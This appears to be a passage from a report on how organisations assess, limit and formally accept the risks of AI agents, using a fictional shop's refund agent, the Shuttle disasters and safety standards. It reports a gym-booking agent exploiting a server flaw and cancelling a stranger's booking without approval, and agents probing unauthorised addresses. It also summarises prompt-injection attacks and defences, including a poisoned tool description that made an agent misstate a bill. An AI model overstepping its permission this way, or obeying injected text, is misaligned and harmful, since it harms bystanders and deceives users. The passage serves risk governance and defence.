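Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute, writing for the country's industry department, say that conventional risk management assesses each new activity before deployment and expects a full account of what the activity includes. The assessor of a broad agent has to approve a system whose possible activities nobody can list, and which may not behave the same way twice. They say many assessors refuse, so many projects never get past the experimental stage. The usual solution is to restrict the agent until it fits conventional assessment.

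The evidence for this is fairly thin. Reid and colleagues don't count the stalled projects, and their source for the requirement of a full list is a blog post by Quinton Anderson, one of the practitioners they consulted. Their description of the market in mid-2026 fits the argument. The companies they spoke to mostly use agents internally, where people or software tests can check the output, or put tightly restricted ones in front of customers. But companies might also do this because agents are unreliable, or because they fear for their reputation.

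Conventional assessment may also be more flexible than the argument assumes. The shop never listed everything a new employee with a browser might do. Reid and colleagues suggest that an organisation could treat an agent somewhat like an apprentice and gather evidence of its fitness over time. They add that nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it answerable, so the accountability would not be the same. A good track record also covers only the situations that have come up so far.

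Private users don't have to convince an assessor, so anyone can install a broad agent at home and approve it themselves, whether or not they have thought about the risk.

### The gym booking

In August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC published *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot* (Sharma, 2026). It reported that Andrew, an employee of an Australian AI company, had asked OpenClaw, an agent running Anthropic's Claude, to book a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve classes long before the gym meant to allow it.

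Andrew, who was fourth on the waiting list for another class, then asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. It replied that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1," it wrote, and reported that Andrew was now third (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI Genie in the Wild*; message reproduced in Willison, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) published advice on the case the next day, noting that Andrew had not explicitly approved removing that person and that the agent could not reverse it.

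Andrew asked whether something was possible, and the agent found out by doing it. OODA Loop's *ai agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class* quotes what he later wrote: "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful."

ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but booking a gym class seems low-risk. Its recommendation that a person review actions involving outside services or other users is more relevant here. Still, a prompt to approve cancelling a numbered reservation would have helped Andrew only if it showed whose reservation it was.

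An inventory entry for "book a class" would not have covered the removal of somebody else's booking. An entry for "cancel a booking" might have revealed the problem, but only through its limits field. Whoever filled in that field would have written "Andrew's own bookings" and then had to name the software that enforces the limit. The only candidate was the gym's server, which nobody had checked. The entry most likely to prevent the problem describes an effect on a type of record, such as "never change a record that belongs to somebody else". Software on Andrew's side could have enforced this by storing his booking numbers and blocking the cancellation of any others. Preventing the early reservations would have required a separate limit on dates, and Andrew would have had to know the gym's rule.

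### Narrowing the tools

The simplest reply to the objection is to remove the open-ended tool. The shop could replace the browser with a tool that accepts a tracking number and returns the parcel's status. The team can then fill in a complete row for it, with an effect, a credential and limits that the team can test.

But the agent can no longer file a claim, or use a courier whose website works differently, until a developer adds a tool for it. Reid and colleagues think that narrow agents suit straightforward, high-volume work that needs more flexibility than ordinary software offers, such as turning customers' documents into structured data. They also say that restricting an agent this way makes it far less general-purpose and leaves it mainly narrow, procedural tasks.

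Du and colleagues measured how much restricting tools can reduce an agent's success at its tasks in an extreme case. They compared ways of protecting agents from prompt injection, including Tool Filter, which restricts the tools available for a task. On DTap, a set of simulated workplaces from 14 fields, Tool Filter cut the share of successful attacks from 38.7% to 11.2%. But the agent's success at ordinary tasks, with no attack under way, fell from 80.7% to 29.0%. On AgentDyn, whose tasks require the agent to change its plans as it learns more, Tool Filter stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. A team that chooses tools by hand for a job it knows well should see a much smaller drop. It would still have to consider how the remaining tools combine, as with the email that revealed a purchase.

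### Listing effects and reachable resources

If the shop keeps the browser, it can stop trying to list actions and list what the agent can reach and what kinds of change it may make there. For the parcel work, the list might look like this:

| Kind of effect | Where | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read a page | The shop's three couriers | Allowed |
| Submit a claim | The couriers' claim forms | Allowed for orders the courier has marked as lost |
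| Spend money or accept an offer | Anywhere | An employee approves |
| Change account settings | Anywhere | Blocked |
| Change a record that isn't the shop's | Anywhere | Blocked |
| Anything the software can't classify | Anywhere | An employee approves |

This gives an assessor a finite table again, so they can ask how bad the worst claim form could be without knowing which buttons the agent will press. Reid and colleagues recommend the same approach to resources. The agent may connect only to services on an approved list, and software treats an address supplied by an outsider as text to read rather than somewhere to connect. The shop loses some flexibility, since the agent can't help with a parcel from a fourth courier, and employees must handle whatever falls into the last row.

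A list of approved sites would not have protected the stranger on the waiting list, because the gym's website would have been approved. The rows about effects would have mattered, but they are harder to enforce because software must predict what a request will do before sending it. This is feasible when each tool has a name and a definition. Du and colleagues had a language model label every tool according to whether it only reads, changes data or contacts an outside party. It is harder in a browser, where a button marked "Continue" may open the next page or accept a settlement of 20 dollars. The more often the software predicts wrongly, the less accurately the table describes what the agent can do without review.

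### Forbidding named outcomes

A team can also start with the outcomes it most wants to avoid. The shop might decide that the agent must never change a password, send customer data to anyone except the courier handling the parcel, or give up a claim worth more than 100 dollars. Testers can then try to make the agent do each of these things, by every route the team can think of. A good prohibition rarely interferes with legitimate tasks, so the agent stays nearly as useful.

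A rule that forbids an outcome only works if somebody has thought of that outcome. Before August 2026, few people would have told a booking agent not to remove strangers from a waiting list. It helps to state what the agent may affect instead. "Cancel only bookings made for Andrew" is about as short as "don't cancel other people's bookings", but it also covers class passes, guest places and anything else with a reservation number, even if nobody thought of it.

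Neither wording works for some outcomes, because no single request causes them. The shop can block a password change when the agent tries it, but it can't enforce "the customer must not be misled" by blocking one request, because whether the customer is misled depends on what they already know and on everything the agent has written.

### Limits that accumulate while the agent runs

Limits on how much a system can do in total work even when nobody can predict the steps it will take. The shop's daily cap on refunds is one example, and similar caps can cover emails, deletions or requests to outside sites. An assessor can then calculate the most the system could do in a given time, as long as the software counts the right thing.

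RATION, which Du and colleagues built at the search company Perplexity and Purdue University, applies this idea to a whole task. Before the task starts, a language model turns the details of the user's request into rules, such as who may receive an email, the largest single transfer, or the total number of messages. The model also matches the request to a category of similar past tasks. Each category has a list of permitted tools and limits on the number of tool calls, calls that change data or contact an outside party, and tokens (the word fragments a model processes). By default, Du and colleagues set each of these limits at the 95th percentile of past runs without an attack, so roughly one normal run in twenty would exceed it.

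While the agent works, ordinary software checks each call before it runs and adds it to the running totals, which it doesn't combine into one risk score. If a call breaks a rule from the request or uses a tool outside the list, the software blocks it. If a call would exceed a threshold, the software holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider. It also raises the threshold by half, so the agent can propose the same call again and continue.

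These thresholds therefore slow an agent down without capping what it does. Suppose the threshold for changes is 10. After six interventions it stands at:

10 × 1.5⁶ ≈ 114

A persistent agent could make more than 100 changes in a task where 10 would normally be plenty. The software strictly enforces totals that come from the user's request, but not this usual number of changes.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four collections of simulated tasks. The figures show the results without any defence and then with RATION.

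| Test collection | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

This is a much better tradeoff than Tool Filter. The agent completes about as many ordinary tasks as before, and the drop on AgentDyn is well within the margin of error. On DTap, the hardest of the four benchmarks, about one attack in six still succeeds.

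The researchers also switched on the parts of RATION one at a time. On AgentDyn, rules about single actions, drawn from the user's request, cut successful attacks from 53.7% to 22.4%. Adding totals drawn from the request cut them to 9.1%, and adding the tool lists cut them to 5.9%. Adding the thresholds from past runs cut them to 1.4%, but tasks completed under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. In the telecom part of DTap, the thresholds didn't reduce attacks. So most of the protection came from what the user had specified. People who give an agent an open-ended job tend to specify very little; for example, "Sort out my lost parcels" includes no recipient or amount.

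RATION also helped when nobody was attacking. In one test, a web page the user had asked for was missing. In 83.3% of runs, agents without a defence reacted by probing addresses they had no permission to try. This fell to 25% with the best of the other defences and to zero with RATION. The percentages look like fractions of 12 runs. If so, RATION's true failure rate could still plausibly be one in five.

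The results are less encouraging than the table suggests for the agents that prompted the enumeration objection. Du and colleagues took the past runs from the same test collections as the new tasks, so the history was unusually relevant. When a request matches no category, RATION permits every tool and applies the highest thresholds of any category, which gives the agent the most freedom on the tasks people know least about. An organisation could instead send such requests to a person. Du and colleagues also acknowledge that the software has less to check when a tool accepts free-form commands. RATION can therefore check least on browsers and command lines, which are also the hardest tools to inventory.

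The gym case would probably have gone undetected. Removing one person takes one call, which is unlikely to exceed a threshold, and Andrew's question contained no rule against it. Harm that never passes through a tool would probably go undetected too. In one attack on RATION, the attacker altered a tool's description so that the agent would round bills up. The agent looked up the right customer, found a bill of $75.89 and told the user it was $80.00. Counting tool calls would not have revealed the false amount, but restoring the original tool descriptions before each run stopped nearly all attacks of this kind.

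### Approving the plan

Reid and colleagues raise the possibility of approving each plan instead of approving the agent once. Nobody can list everything the shop's browser agent might do, but an employee can read its plan for one lost lamp, which is to look up the parcel, file a claim for 60 dollars and email the customer. The actions for that one task can therefore be listed in advance. People also seem to engage more with plans than with single prompts.

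The plan may not match what the agent finds on the courier's website. If the courier offers 40 dollars instead of 60, the agent must either stop and ask or depart from what the employee approved. Frequent stops use up the time the agent was supposed to save. If the agent may improvise, the employee has approved only the steps that go as planned.

Software can keep an agent to a fixed plan. In what Reid and colleagues call plan-as-code, one model writes the plan as a program, and a separate interpreter runs it, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks transfers to unapproved destinations. They cite the research behind CaMeL, which Du and colleagues tested. With CaMeL, the agent completed 68.7% of ordinary tasks on DTap, compared with 80.7% without a defence, and 28.4% of attacks still succeeded. On AgentDyn, where the right next step depends on what the agent finds, it completed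 no tasks.

Plan approval also misses actions an agent takes while planning. Andrew's agent removed the stranger while working out whether Andrew could move up, before there was any plan for him to read. Plan approval can prevent this only if the agent has separate, read-only credentials for the planning stage. The shop could let its agent view the courier's site only without logging in until an employee approves the claim, but some sites show nothing useful to visitors who haven't logged in.

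### Claims the inventory can support

Even when the shop's inventory includes a browser, it can support statements about what the agent can reach. The team can check, for example, that the agent can open three courier sites and that the accounts it uses there have no saved payment card. The team can also check that the agent can file at most 20 claims a day, provided that software counts the claims and a tester has tried to file a twenty-first. To judge severity, the team can assume that the agent will at some point do anything its accounts allow, including things nobody wanted. This gives an assessor a worst case to consider without a list of the steps that lead to it.

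The inventory can't show that it lists every action the agent can take, or that permitted steps will never combine to cause harm. Nor can it show how likely the agent is to take an action nobody has thought of. Passing every test puts an upper limit on how often the agent fails at similar requests, but an open-ended agent will also receive requests unlike those in the tests.

The shop can only partly check claims that depend on somebody else's software. The worst case for a courier account assumes that the courier's server refuses requests the account has no right to make, an assumption that failed for the gym's server. The shop can't properly test this on the live site, because it would have to try to change a stranger's parcel. It can ask the courier for evidence, block such requests on its own side where it can recognise them, or write "unknown" in the row. If the assessor will accept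 only a complete list of actions, the shop has to remove the browser and build the tracking tool.

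## Recording an accepted risk and who may sign for it

Suppose the shop drops the browser and wants to release its agent with the original six actions. It has estimated what wrong refunds would cost and limited what an attacker could take. Somebody now has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is "willing to accept without additional mitigation". By that definition, whether a risk is acceptable depends on the authority's decision, which a calculation can inform. Two companies could face the same expected loss, and one could accept it while the other refuses. The record therefore has to show who decided, what they knew and what they agreed to.

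### The entry for refunds

A full entry for the shop's refunds might look like this, with invented people, dates and test results.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Refund an order without prior review, up to 100 dollars in total per order (agent release 14, refund tool 3.2) |
| Scenarios | (a) The agent refunds an order that doesn't qualify. (b) An attacker finds a message that makes the agent pay, and repeats it until staff notice. |
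| Evidence | Of 1,200 refunds the agent issued in tests with known answers, 12 were wrong. Of 60 attempts to talk it into an undue refund, 3 succeeded. The tool rejected every test refund above either limit, and no money moved. |
| Controls | Limits of 100 dollars per order and 6,000 dollars a day, both in the refund tool. A clerk checks the total every working day and 100 randomly chosen refunds every week. |
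| Residual risk | (a) About 280 dollars a week, plausibly 145 to 490. (b) Up to 12,000 dollars per attack, if staff notice within two days. |
| Alternatives rejected | An employee approves every refund: costs about 146 dollars a week and saves about 140. The payment provider enforces the daily cap: safer, but not available before April. A cap of 4,500 dollars: would block honest refunds on busy days. |
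| Who bears the harm | The shop loses the money. Honest customers wait a day if an attack uses up the cap. |
| Risk owner | Tom Brandt, payments manager |
| Accepted by | Ruth Adler, finance director, who may accept losses of up to 25,000 dollars. Inge Larsen, head of customer support, agreed on behalf of customers. Both signed on 4 January 2027. |
| Conditions | Brandt switches agent refunds off before any period of more than two days in which nobody will check the total. He moves the cap to the provider by 30 April. |
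| Expiry | 30 June 2027. After that, the refund tool sends the agent's requests to staff. |
| Reopens if | Four or more of the week's 100 checked refunds are wrong; refunds reach the daily cap; somebody finds a new way to make the agent pay; the model, instructions, tool, limits or key change; a new finance director takes over |

The evidence row gives counts because "1%" alone would not show how uncertain the figure is. Twelve errors in 1,200 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.75%, so Adler is accepting a weekly loss that could be around 490 dollars rather than 280.

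The shop also has to choose carefully how many wrong refunds in the weekly sample will reopen the entry. With a threshold of four and a true error rate of 1%, a sample of 100 will cause a false alarm in about 1.8% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the rate rises to 3%, the sample will reach the threshold in about 35% of weeks, so the shop would notice after three weeks on average. A threshold of two would catch the change sooner, but it would also cause false alarms in a quarter of ordinary weeks, and the staff would soon ignore them.

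The record should include rejected alternatives because the reasons for rejecting them can stop applying. For example, if the team did without a spending cap because the payment provider didn't offer one, that reason no longer holds once the provider does. The Department of Defense requires its hazard records to list both the measures a team identified and the ones it selected, so a reader can at least see which ones the team passed over. The department also keeps the system configuration behind each acceptance for the life of the system. Without it, nobody could later tell which version Adler had accepted.

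### A vague entry

A hurried team might write this instead:

> Risk: AI may issue incorrect refunds. Rating: medium. Mitigation: human oversight and monitoring. Status: accepted by the business. Next review: periodic.

Suppose an attacker takes 30,000 dollars over a five-day holiday. Under the full entry, Brandt had promised to switch refunds off and didn't, and the loss is more than Adler accepted or had the authority to accept. Under the vague entry, nobody has broken a promise. It rates the risk "medium", which is compatible with any loss. It names "the business" instead of a person who could be asked what they knew, and it calls for periodic review without setting a date. The words "human oversight" are misleading, because no person reviews these refunds before they go out.

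Vague entries also benefit the people involved, which may be why they persist. Brandt would be in less trouble under the second entry. An organisation that wants entries like the first has to treat a missed condition as something to fix, at least some of the time, or its managers will learn not to write conditions down.

### Who signs in four fields

Adler can sign because the shop's rules let a finance director accept losses of that size. Other fields have quite different rules about who may accept a risk.

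| Field | Who decides | What the decision covers | Who speaks for the people exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military equipment | An official whose rank rises with the risk | One hazard, in one configuration | A user representative, who must agree to serious and high risks |
| US federal computer systems | One authorising official | The whole system | A privacy official, if the system holds personal data |
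| Medical devices | The manufacturer | Each residual risk, then all of them together | Nobody directly, but the manufacturer must disclose significant residual risks |
| English health software | The maker, then the care organisation | Hazards of the product, then of its local use | A clinical safety officer |

Risk acceptance has been central to the US military's safety standard since its 1977 revision, according to Smith's *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882* (2008). Under the Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), a programme manager may accept risks no higher than medium. Serious risks go to the level of a programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes, and high risks to the top acquisition official of the military service or agency.

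The user representative comes from the command that will use the equipment or, during a test, from the one responsible for the people exposed, and must be a peer of the accepting authority so that a junior officer doesn't have to refuse a general. According to NDIA slides (2015), this lets the people who operate and maintain a system block a risk they find unacceptable. The shop's entry likewise requires Larsen's agreement. The rules may change, since by 2024 a working group had found 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E. According to NDIA, the Air Force planned to draft a successor, 882F, if the group recommended one.

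NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, last revised in 2018, has a single senior official accept the risk of a whole US federal computer system, and the official can't delegate that decision. The official issues an authorisation to operate, with terms, conditions and usually an end date. A "plan of action and milestones" tracks any weakness the official wants fixed, while an accepted weakness stays in the assessment report and staff watch for changes in the risk. In the shop's entry, moving the cap by April is a repair, and the 280 dollars a week is an accepted loss. It's worth recording the two separately, because a team that kept both on one to-do list could leave the accepted loss there for years as something it meant to fix.

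NIST also covers what happens when the person who signed leaves. A new official has to review the file and either sign for the risk personally or start a new authorisation. The new official may instead set new terms for the old authorisation, but can't extend its end date. An organisation can drop the end date if it monitors the system well enough for the official to keep reviewing the risk.

The scheme looks less orderly in practice. *Outpaced*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Carroll, 2026), describes military programmes searching for any official willing to take them on. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorising officials, who differ in the paperwork they require and the risk they tolerate. There is no central directory of these officials, which encourages programmes to seek out those who seem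 to ask for the least, a practice insiders call "authorizing official shopping".

Carroll also finds that these officials answer for data breaches but not for delays, while programme managers answer for delivery. Military cybersecurity instructions don't formally recognise the operational user. So the department gives users a veto over a serious safety hazard, but no such role when software is insecure or a needed fix is waiting for approval. Carroll relies on documents and practitioners' accounts and found no baseline data on approval times, so it is hard to know how common these problems are. But any organisation with several possible signatories could have them. The shop can avoid some of them by deciding in advance who signs for which risks.

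Medical device makers follow the international standard ISO 14971 (third edition, 2019). Top management sets the policy for which risks are acceptable, and the team writes its criteria into a plan before it evaluates particular risks. This makes it harder to loosen the criteria for a nearly finished product. When a residual risk fails the criteria and further controls aren't practicable, the manufacturer can still accept it if evidence shows that the benefits of using the device outweigh it. The manufacturer then evaluates all the remaining risks together, as the EU's AI Act also requires for high-risk systems.

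The standard defines benefit in terms of health, so a manufacturer can't offset an injury to a patient with lower production costs. Under a similar rule, the shop could use the money the agent saves on staff to justify its own refund losses, but not the exposure of a customer's purchases.

England has two standards for health software because some dangers arise only where people use it. DCB0129 applies to the maker and DCB0160 to the hospital or other care organisation. A maker may test a prescribing system thoroughly without knowing that one ward uses it on a small, old screen. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists the current versions as 4.2 and 3.2 respectively, both from 2018. A consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*.

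The maker appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, and keeps a hazard log. According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, the log should follow each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with timestamps or version control. The maker must also supply a safety case report, which argues from evidence that the product is safe enough for its intended use. The care organisation must be able to make its own assessment from these documents. AI agents need a similar division of work, because a model's developer can measure how often attacks succeed, but only the shop knows that a successful attack could cost it 12,000 dollars.

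### As low as reasonably practicable

A valid signature shows that someone had the authority to accept a risk, but they may still have been wrong to accept it. British safety law tests this by requiring employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Court of Appeal explained the idea in 1949 in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. An employer may stop reducing a risk only if the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the risk, and the employer has to show this.

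This test is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. When the losses are its own, the shop can reasonably decline to spend 146 dollars a week on checks that save 140. If the same mistakes cost customers 140 dollars a week instead, a shop that applied the test to their losses would have to pay for the checks, because 146 dollars is not grossly more than 140.

The Department of Defense is more lenient on this point than ALARP, under which what a particular employer can afford is not supposed to matter. The Department asks for the lowest acceptable level of risk "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance", so a programme that has run out of money can stop reducing risk earlier than a well-funded one.

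The ALARP test depends on which alternatives the team considers. If the shop's team had not thought of a cap at the payment provider, it could have honestly passed the test with a worse control. An outsider who reads the row of rejected alternatives can at least ask what is missing.

### Accepting a risk for someone else

Adler can accept the risk that the shop loses 12,000 dollars. It's less clear on what grounds she could accept the risk that the agent emails details of a customer's purchases to a shared mailbox. The customer didn't choose the agent, gains little from it and may not know that it sends emails unreviewed. An agent can also harm people who don't use it, as when Andrew's agent cancelled a stranger's place at the gym.

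Existing practice offers only partial answers. A military user representative can speak for soldiers, but not for people who live beside the test range. Patients usually benefit from the device that might harm them, and many can refuse it. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that a yearly risk of death is intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them.

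Asking everybody for consent would stop almost any activity, including the shop's delivery vans. But the shop can apply a stricter standard to harm to others, as the British limits do. It can tell customers what the agent does, offer them a person instead, and compensate them for its mistakes without a long argument. It can also give someone the power to refuse on their behalf. Larsen fills that role only weakly, because she works for the shop and may have a budget that the agent helps her meet. A customer panel or an outside reviewer would be more independent, though probably excessive for refunds.

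### Browser agents released with a known weakness

Prompt injection is the clearest published example of developers releasing agents with a risk they have measured but not eliminated. Browser agents are especially exposed because they read pages that strangers wrote. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

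Anthropic tested a new version of its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, against an automated attacker that tries and combines techniques known to work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that 1% of attacks succeeded and describes this as a meaningful risk. At that rate, if an agent faced 100 independent attacks, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would succeed.

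The attack success rate also depends heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the developer's published report on the model's tests. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A buyer who used the coding result in an acceptance record for a desktop agent would greatly understate the risk.

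Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that, among its tests of agents' safety, the largest gains were in this area. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell to 2.0%, from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. As recently as June, Anthropic had reported the best result to date on a Gray Swan benchmark, for Claude Mythos 5. A risk acceptance based on an earlier model's figures would overstate the current risk, and it could understate the risk after an update that weakened the model's resistance.

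If each scenario counts as one independent test, zero in 129 is still compatible with a true rate of about 2.3%. Real attackers also look for techniques that the testers didn't include. The result is for Anthropic's own software, so a company that builds its own agent around the same model can't assume it has the same protection.

Publishing these rates is an improvement, because customers can compare products and see which uses are riskier. But the rates supply only the evidence and part of the residual risk for the record. The customer still has to work out what one successful attack could do with the agent's accounts, and somebody has to accept that risk. A 2% success rate is a minor worry if the agent can only read public pages, but not if it is logged in to a company's bank account.

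### How the Space Shuttle's waivers became routine

NASA had named authorities, written justifications and a review before every flight. It still lost two crews to hazards it had already accepted.

The Shuttle's solid rocket boosters came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. Engineers found erosion on one of these rings after the second flight, in 1981. In late 1982, NASA reclassified the joint because tests had shown that the second ring might not work as a backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so in 1983 the agency waived the requirement and kept flying.

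The damage got worse, and after a flight in April 1985 engineers found that one primary ring had failed and the ring behind it had eroded. The Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, imposed a launch constraint, which required the problem to be resolved or justified before each launch. The booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and then for *Challenger*. On 28 January 1986, a joint failed in cold weather and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

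The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found that the senior managers responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. It concluded in its 1986 report that NASA and the booster's manufacturer had accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time".

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes engineers who analysed each new sign of damage, found reasons to think it tolerable, and recorded it as an acceptable risk under NASA's own procedures. They came to expect the damage, so a slightly worse result on a later flight looked close to normal. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. She disagrees with the common view that managers knowingly broke the rules, and her account is more worrying for anyone designing an acceptance record because following the procedure helped the risk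 grow.

Something similar happened with the foam on the Shuttle's external fuel tank. The design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could hit the orbiter. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights for which it had pictures. Because the orbiters kept returning, NASA came to treat the damage mainly as a maintenance matter. In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. NASA told the tank project to find the cause, then let the deadline slip until after *Columbia*'s next launch. During that launch, in January 2003, foam struck the left wing. *Columbia* broke apart during reentry, and its crew of seven died.

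### Whether expiry dates and reopening conditions would have helped

An expiry date alone would probably not have saved *Challenger*. The launch constraint already forced a new decision before every flight, so in effect Mulloy kept renewing an expired acceptance. The trouble was that earlier successes counted as a reason to renew. The Shuttle had flown successfully 24 times before the accident, but 24 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 12%. The eroded rings were much better evidence, and they were a reason not to renew.

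Expiry dates might have helped with risks that nobody was looking at. The Columbia board counted 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the orbiter and kill its crew, and found that more than 36% of them had gone ten years without a review. But reviewing all of them every year would have meant about 13 each working day, and reviewers at that pace would soon be approving them out of habit. So it makes sense to set early expiry dates for the worst risks and later ones for the rest.

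Conditions for reopening an accepted risk are more promising, though the Shuttle's record is mixed here too. The 1985 damage reopened the question and led to the launch constraint, but the same project could set the constraint aside, and no rule required the people above it to review that decision. The Columbia board recommended an independent technical authority with sole power to grant waivers from technical requirements, which would take the decision away from managers with a launch schedule to keep.

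NASA responded differently in July 2005, when the first flight after the loss of *Columbia* also shed a large piece of foam. It grounded the shuttles for almost a year and removed the part of the tank's insulation that had come loose. The memory of seven deaths may explain this response better than any rule does, so the response isn't strong evidence that the new arrangements worked.

This suggests that Adler should need fresh evidence to renew the shop's acceptance of the risk, such as the weekly samples and a new round of attacks, because six months without a complaint may only mean that nobody noticed the wrong refunds. If four of the 100 checked refunds are wrong, nobody should be able to raise the threshold to five at the meeting about them. A second renewal on the same grounds should go to someone above Adler who doesn't depend on the agent's savings.

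The refund tool can enforce the date itself, which NASA's paperwork couldn't do. This will create pressure to extend the date, because customers will be waiting for their money on 1 July and one more week will seem harmless. The shop could allow a single one-week extension and have the software block a second.

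## Release checklists and go-live approval

Adler has accepted the risk of refunds, but an approver still has to decide whether to release the shop's agent as a whole. The approver needs the action inventory, risk assessments, test results, acceptance records and a rollback plan, which must all describe the same release. If the team tested release 13 but wants to launch release 14, the test results don't describe the agent being launched.

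A rollback plan usually explains how staff will return to the previous version if something goes wrong. That would stop the shop's agent from issuing more wrong refunds, but it wouldn't recover the money already paid. The plan therefore also needs to cover how staff will find the affected orders, what they will tell customers and who pays. Financial firms' plans often include messages to customers, according to *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority of how these firms change their software.

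The approver can approve the release, approve it with limits, postpone it or refuse it. Limits might exclude one action or one group of customers, and software should enforce them. A postponement should name the missing evidence and the person who will supply it. A refusal means more evidence wouldn't help and the team has to change the design. For example, the approver should refuse an agent with the broad customer tool that lets an impostor take over an account, however well it did in tests.

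### An approver without a deadline

Suppose the shop's product manager has promised to have the agent ready for a sale that starts on 11 January. If the same manager approves the release, a failed test on 8 January threatens that promise, and the manager will be strongly tempted to explain the failure away. The Space Shuttle's booster manager faced similar pressure when he waived the launch constraint.

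Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes a team of launch coordination engineers who sign off on launches they consider safe. They belong to site reliability engineering, the part of the company that keeps services running, so they have an incentive to put reliability first.

An approver can also be too cautious, because someone blamed for failures but not for delays has little reason to approve anything. Google found that inexperienced reliability engineers were sometimes averse to change. When it set up a full-time launch team in 2004, it made the team responsible for launching quickly as well as safely. The team also had to tell everyone involved how likely a failure was whenever a launch cut corners.

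In the shop, the approver could be Leila Noor, a fictional head of IT operations. Noor is on call when the agent fails, but her staff also handle the request queue that the agent is supposed to shorten. She doesn't report to the product manager.

When a release date can't move, an approver can still reduce what goes live on it. Google once hosted a website that tracked Santa Claus's journey, a project with a fixed deadline. On Christmas Eve 2011, the service that supplied the site's satellite images received 25 times its normal peak traffic. Engineers had built in switches to turn features off, which they called "Make-children-cry switches". The shop could start its sale with an agent that only answers questions about orders.

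### Ten questions for autonomous actions

Noor could use a checklist like this one. A "no" should lead to a limit or a postponement, even if it doesn't always mean a refusal.

| Question | Evidence that counts as a yes |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the inventory match what this release can do? | A dated comparison of tools, permissions and logged calls, with an explanation for every mismatch |
| 2. Does software outside the model enforce every limit? | One allowed and one denied request for each limit, with the result read from the target system |
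| 3. Where a person reviews an action, do they catch mistakes? | The share of planted bad requests that reviewers refused; for unreviewed actions, the word "none" in the inventory |
| 4. Did the tests resemble the real work? | The number of tests and failures, where the requests came from, and who determined the right answers |
| 5. Has somebody outside the team tried to misuse the agent? | A log of attempts and successes, including attempts that combine several actions |
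| 6. Has the right person accepted every remaining risk? | A signed, unexpired record for each risk, and no entries without a rating or a decision |
| 7. Will staff notice a failure as quickly as the loss estimates require? | A simulated failure at the worst time of the week, and the hours until somebody reacted |
| 8. Can the person on duty stop the agent without help? | A timed drill at night, with a count of the actions that went through before the agent stopped |
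| 9. Can staff put right what they can't undo? | A test customer who reports a mistake, reaches a person and gets a remedy within a day |
| 10. Does software reduce the agent's powers when results get worse? | A test that reaches the agreed threshold, after which the refund tool sends requests to staff |

Asking for evidence can expose mistakes in records that look complete. Refunds are capped at 6,000 dollars per calendar day, and Adler accepted a loss of up to 12,000 dollars per attack because staff were supposed to notice within two days. The clerk checks the refund total at 5 p.m. every working day. To answer question 7, a tester starts a simulated attack at 6 p.m. on a Friday, without moving any money. The clerk notices at 5 p.m. on Monday. The attack has then run on four calendar days, so a real attacker could have taken 24,000 dollars.

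Noor can still approve the release if the refund tool sends requests to staff from Friday's check until Monday morning. On other days, an attacker can take at most two daily caps between checks, or $12,000, the amount Adler accepted. Some customers will wait over the weekend for their refunds. Noor can remove this weekend restriction if the shop adds an automatic alert that reaches someone on Saturdays and Sundays.

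### Google's launch reviews

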